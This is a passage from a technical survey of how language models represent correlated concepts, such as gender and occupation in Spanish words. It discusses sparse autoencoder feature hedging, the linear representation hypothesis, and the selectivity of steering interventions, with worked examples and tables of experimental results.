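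They offer the result as an explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders, but a sparse autoencoder can itself have too few features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained one with a single learned feature on data with two orthogonal true features. The second was active 20% of the time when the first was active and 10% otherwise. Unless the sparsity penalty was high, the learned feature included part of the second true feature, because this reduced reconstruction error. With two learned features, the autoencoder separated the true features correctly.

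Chanin and colleagues found the same effect in autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2b. It was much stronger in autoencoders with 4,096 features or fewer, but was still present in those with 65,536. A sparse autoencoder that merges gender and occupation is therefore weak evidence that the language model merges them.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Merging two concepts in the linear example can be described as a loss of information, but also as the kind of overlap that Prieto and colleagues consider useful. When gender and occupation share one dimension, the reconstruction of gender is half its own signal and half interference from occupation. This interference supplies the missing half of the signal for the 90% of words that fit the stereotype and cancels the signal for the other 10%.

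Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if it overlaps with others and a linear decoder still recovers it well enough. In one test, they set the $R^2$ threshold at 0.5. The merged gender and occupation features each have an $R^2$ of 0.9, so both would pass even though *enfermero* and *ingeniera* have identical representations. A high average $R^2$ therefore doesn't establish that a model can represent unusual combinations. Meaningful clusters don't establish this either, since Prieto and colleagues found them even among words with an $R^2$ below 0.3.

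The covariance matrix of the two concepts in the table has rank 1 only if they are perfectly correlated, so representing them in one dimension loses information if any words don't fit the stereotype. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why correlated pairs collapsed in the older toy models. Every principal component of the data in those models carried substantial variance, whereas a few components capture most of the variance in real text.

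The training task also matters. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify which of seven classes had the most evidence, using a two-dimensional representation. When the evidence for two classes tended to appear together, the networks made the directions of those classes orthogonal. Stevinson and colleagues call this interference avoidance. It probably happens because, when both classes have evidence, the answer depends on the difference in their evidence, and merging their directions would remove that difference.

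Next-token prediction often requires such choices too. If every context determines which of the four Spanish words comes next, a model that gives *enfermero* and *ingeniera* the same vector has a loss of at least 0.07 nats per occurrence of the four words. Whether it uses a dimension to avoid this loss depends on how common the words are and what else the dimension could represent. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the representations of month names became nearly orthogonal at a size where those of the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped.

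## Whether one concept can be changed without the other

When gender and occupation share a single dimension, neither can change without the other. With more dimensions, it may be possible to change one alone. Trying to do so is a stricter test of whether the two are separate than probing is, because an intervention has to change gender and leave occupation as it was, while a probe only has to detect gender.

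### The intervention theorem

Park and colleagues consider adding the embedding direction $\bar f_W$ of a concept $W$ to a context's embedding just before the softmax. This direction is orthogonal to the unembedding direction $\bar g_Z$ of every causally separable concept $Z$. Take two words that differ only in $Z$. After the addition of $c\bar f_W$, their log-odds are

$$\alpha\,\big(f(x)+c\,\bar f_W\big)\cdot\bar g_Z = \alpha\, f(x)\cdot\bar g_Z.$$

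The term with $c$ is zero, so the odds stay the same however strong the intervention is. For two words that differ only in $W$, the term is positive, so the odds rise with $c$.

In the slanted parallelogram, the gender step is (1, 0), the occupation step is (2, 1) and the embedding direction for gender is (1, −2). Adding the embedding direction multiplies the odds of a woman over a man by 2.7 for both occupations and leaves the odds of a nurse over an engineer unchanged. Adding the gender step instead would have the same effect on gender, but would also multiply the odds of a nurse over an engineer by 7.4.

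The theorem has strong premises. Every concept it covers must have an unembedding direction, and each word must reveal the concept's value, which rules out the English word "nurse" for gender. The intervention also acts on the final embedding, so no later layers process the change.

The embedding direction must also exist, and this condition is harder to meet as the number of concepts grows. In $d$ dimensions, only the zero vector is orthogonal to $d$ linearly independent directions, so no intervention can hold $d$ such concepts constant while changing another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a small example where three independent concepts compressed into two dimensions can't stay orthogonal, and changing one affects the others.

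### Interventions in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues checked whether the concept directions they had found in LLaMA-2 work as probes. The French–Spanish direction separated random French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the gender direction did not.

Testing interventions requires embedding directions, which are hard to estimate directly because few prompts differ in exactly one concept. "The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" therefore uses the causal inner product to convert unembedding directions into embedding directions. It takes 15 prompts written by ChatGPT for which "king" is the most likely next word, such as "Long live the", and adds up to 0.4 times a concept's vector to each prompt's embedding. The gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. The capitalisation vector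 raised the odds of "King" over "king" but left those of "queen" over "king" almost unchanged, and the French–Spanish vector had little effect on either.

After "Long live the", both "Queen" and "queen" overtook "king" at a strength of 0.1. At 0.4, the five most likely words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". The separation wasn't perfect. "Queen" was initially more likely than "queen" but fell behind it at 0.2, although the ratio of their probabilities should stay constant under the theorem.

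This experiment provides less evidence than it seems to, because adding a vector to the final embedding shifts the log-odds of two words by the same amount in every context. The 15 prompts change only the starting log-odds, so they are not 15 separate tests. The shift for "King" over "king" equals the strength of the intervention times the causal inner product of the gender direction with the vector from "king" to "King", so the experiment measures orthogonality again.

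The objection to whitening in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* therefore applies here too. The critique also argues that if opposites are orthogonal, steering away from one can't produce the other. Gender also has little to do with capital letters, so this example doesn't show whether an intervention can separate strongly correlated concepts.

### From odds to probabilities

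Constant odds within a pair of words don't guarantee constant probabilities, because the softmax also includes every other word. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "He is my", which could continue with "father", "mother" or "friend".

Suppose "father", "mother" and "friend" have the unembeddings (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the probabilities 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. Adding a positive multiple of (1, 0) to the embedding shifts the odds from "father" to "mother". By the time those two are equally likely, the probability of "friend" has risen from 0.35 to 0.50, although "friend" has nothing to do with gender.

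Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe vector to the average unembedding under the model's current predictions, $\phi(x) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,g(y)$, and then finds the embedding that produces the new average. In the example, this changes only the first coordinate of the average, so the second coordinate, which equals the probability of "friend", stays at 35%.

Park, Nief and colleagues prove that among all embeddings with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose predictions are closest to the original predictions in KL divergence. If the distribution is "concept-factorizable", dual steering also changes everything except the target concept as little as possible. This condition requires the probability of each word in a counterfactual pair to equal the probability of its concept value times the probability of the pair. For the four Spanish words, gender and occupation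 would have to be independent in every context involved. The proportions in the table violate this, so the second guarantee does not cover the kind of dependence that makes selective change difficult.

Park, Nief and colleagues compared the two methods in Gemma-3-4B on concepts such as verb tense and English versus French. Dual steering preserved the unrelated part of the distribution better on all three measures. The difference between the methods doesn't depend on the factorization, but the theorem also requires a probe that gives the concept's exact probability at every possible embedding, which they call stringent. They tested steering only at the softmax layer, but in practice people often steer earlier layers.

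### Recovering directions from correlated data

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested extraction methods on concepts whose correlation they could control. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, labelled for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
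- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

They varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain from 0 to 1 in the training sentences by sampling some combinations of sentiment and domain more often. The test sentences had no such correlation.

They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B without changing the models' weights, then trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. One kind, the sparse-shift autoencoder, is based on the theory of sparse shifts and learns from the differences between the activations for two sentences. They scored each concept value by the correlation between the true label and either the probe's output or the best-matching autoencoder feature.

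Probes scored highest at correlations up to 0.9, but their scores held steady only up to 0.5 and then fell. SpADE, an autoencoder designed for irregularly shaped concepts, also held steady up to 0.5. Sparse-shift autoencoders scored about the same at correlations up to 1.0. The results were similar when Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead, and probe scores dropped sharply at 0.9.

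The result at 1.0 calls for some caution because perfectly correlated concepts can't be distinguished without further assumptions. Mueller and colleagues describe sampling sentiment evenly outside the science domain, so some positive sentences about other subjects may have remained. They also trained the sparse-shift autoencoders on the final layer and the others on a middle layer, so the comparison is less direct.

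The two models had learned their representations from ordinary text and stayed frozen, so the correlation could affect how directions were recovered but not how they formed. Linear probes could identify each concept almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on the others, so the information was separable. The experiment shows that correlated data can lead to estimated directions that mix concepts even when the representation keeps them separate. Testing how directions form would require training a new language model at each level of correlation.

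### Steering one feature moves several concepts

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether the recovered features could change one concept at a time. They set the best-matching feature for each concept value to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in log-odds for every value.

They define selectivity as a feature's effect on its target divided by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts. Independence is the effect of a target's own feature on it, divided by the sum of the effects of other concepts' features. The table gives the averages:

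| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse-shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse-shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

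Every average is below 1, so the unintended effects typically added up to more than the intended effect, although individually they were smaller. For example, the concepts other than sentiment have eight values in total, so a sentiment feature with a selectivity of 0.5 has an average unintended effect a quarter the size of its intended effect. Some features did much better, with selectivity as high as 1.29 and independence as high as 1.67.

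Stronger correlation didn't consistently make these scores worse. For Top-K autoencoders, selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 in Gemma. Since the scores were already low at a correlation of 0.1, correlation in the extraction data can't be the main cause of the unintended effects.

The standard measures of disentanglement did not predict this problem. By those measures, most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Choosing features by their influence on the final probes instead of by correlation produced larger effects but slightly lower selectivity.

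Perfect correlation did seem to mix the concepts in some of the generated text. Mueller and colleagues steered Gemma towards science after the prompt "Once upon a time,". With an autoencoder trained on uncorrelated concepts, the story was about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. With one trained on concepts with a correlation of 1, the girl had a heart condition and was also described as "brave".

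The sum of two features' separate steering effects almost exactly predicted the effect of steering both at once, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. The features therefore had almost no interaction, yet each still changed several concepts.

### Languages as correlated concepts

Languages are a more natural test because they share words, spelling and history. *When Language Representations Interact* used translations as approximate counterfactual pairs for four Germanic and four Romance languages. The direction for Italian versus Portuguese partly separated French text from Spanish text, although neither French nor Spanish was used to estimate it. Directions involving German overlapped with capitalisation, probably because German capitalises all its nouns.

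Adding a language direction in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B generally shifted the log-odds of translated words as expected, by an amount that grew with the strength of the intervention and varied between language pairs. It gave only limited control over the generated text, and that control depended heavily on the context and on how the tokeniser split words. A direction can therefore change the odds within selected word pairs without reliably changing the language of a passage.

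The paper also reports that the languages of each family form the corners of a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), and that this simplex is nearly orthogonal to the direction for the whole family. This result is weak evidence of a learned hierarchy, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same shapes for categories of random objects and for untrained unembeddings.

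Another experiment casts doubt on the causal inner product. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, transferred concept directions between languages in 17 models, with and without whitening by the unembedding covariance. Whitening improved the transfer in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with a fake covariance matrix that had the same variances but random directions improved it in 51.0%. The experiment measured transfer rather than selective change, but it showed no benefit from the particular directions that the causal inner product uses.

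### Why separate directions can have joint effects

Later layers can combine concepts that an earlier layer keeps apart. Suppose a middle layer stores gender $z_1$ and occupation $z_2$ along perpendicular directions, and the following layers turn $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(z_1,\ z_2 + 0.8z_1)$. Raising gender by 1 in the middle layer then raises the final value of occupation by 0.8. The effect of changing both concepts is still exactly the sum of the effects of changing each one alone, which was nearly true in Mueller and colleagues' results.

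This can explain their results for features from the middle layer, but probably not for the sparse-shift autoencoders. If they steered with these at the final layer, where they trained them, no later layer came between the intervention and the probes. The effects would then add up automatically, and any unintended effect would have to come from the overlap between the feature's vector and the probes for other concepts.

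A model may also have learned that the concepts depend on each other. Take a context in which the four Spanish words have the proportions in the table, and multiply the odds of a woman over a man by nine for both occupations:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *enfermera* | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| *ingeniera* | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| *enfermero* | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| *ingeniero* | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Nurses are still nine times as likely as engineers among women, and engineers are still nine times as likely as nurses among men. These are the odds that the intervention theorem would hold constant, although it doesn't apply here because the gender steps aren't parallel. While these odds stay the same, the overall probability of a nurse rises from 50% to 82%. To keep it at 50% with the same log-odds ratio and the same share of women, the odds of a nurse among women would have to fall from 9 to about 1.2.

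Whether the intervention is selective therefore depends on what should stay the same. It preserves the odds of each occupation within each gender, but it fails the stricter requirement in *When Language Representations Interact* that the distribution of the other concept stay unchanged. The rise in nurses is a correct inference if the corpus describes the world accurately and someone learns that the person is a woman, but it is a failure if the aim is to change only a character's gender.

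Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, provide evidence that models learn such associations. They used a survey in which 1,750 people each rated some of 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each of 32 scales, they built a direction in Llama models from ten pairs of antonyms. When people's ratings on two scales were similar, the scales' directions tended to have a high cosine similarity. The first three principal components of the 32 directions explained over 45% of their variance in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one. They would explain about 9% if the directions were orthogonal and of equal length.

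They then changed a word's representation along one scale and asked the model to rate the word on another. For example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" would probably make the model describe it as softer. The size of these effects was strongly related to the cosine between the two directions. Both these effects and those on the intended scale were much smaller in the larger model, so the reduction doesn't show that the larger model separates the concepts better.

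Because the intervention changed only the tokens of the rated word, it influenced the answer through later layers. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect was already in the vector and how much those layers added. Antonyms also aren't strict counterfactual pairs. "Beautiful" and "ugly" differ in how positive they are as well as in appearance, so the estimated directions may overlap more than the model's own directions.
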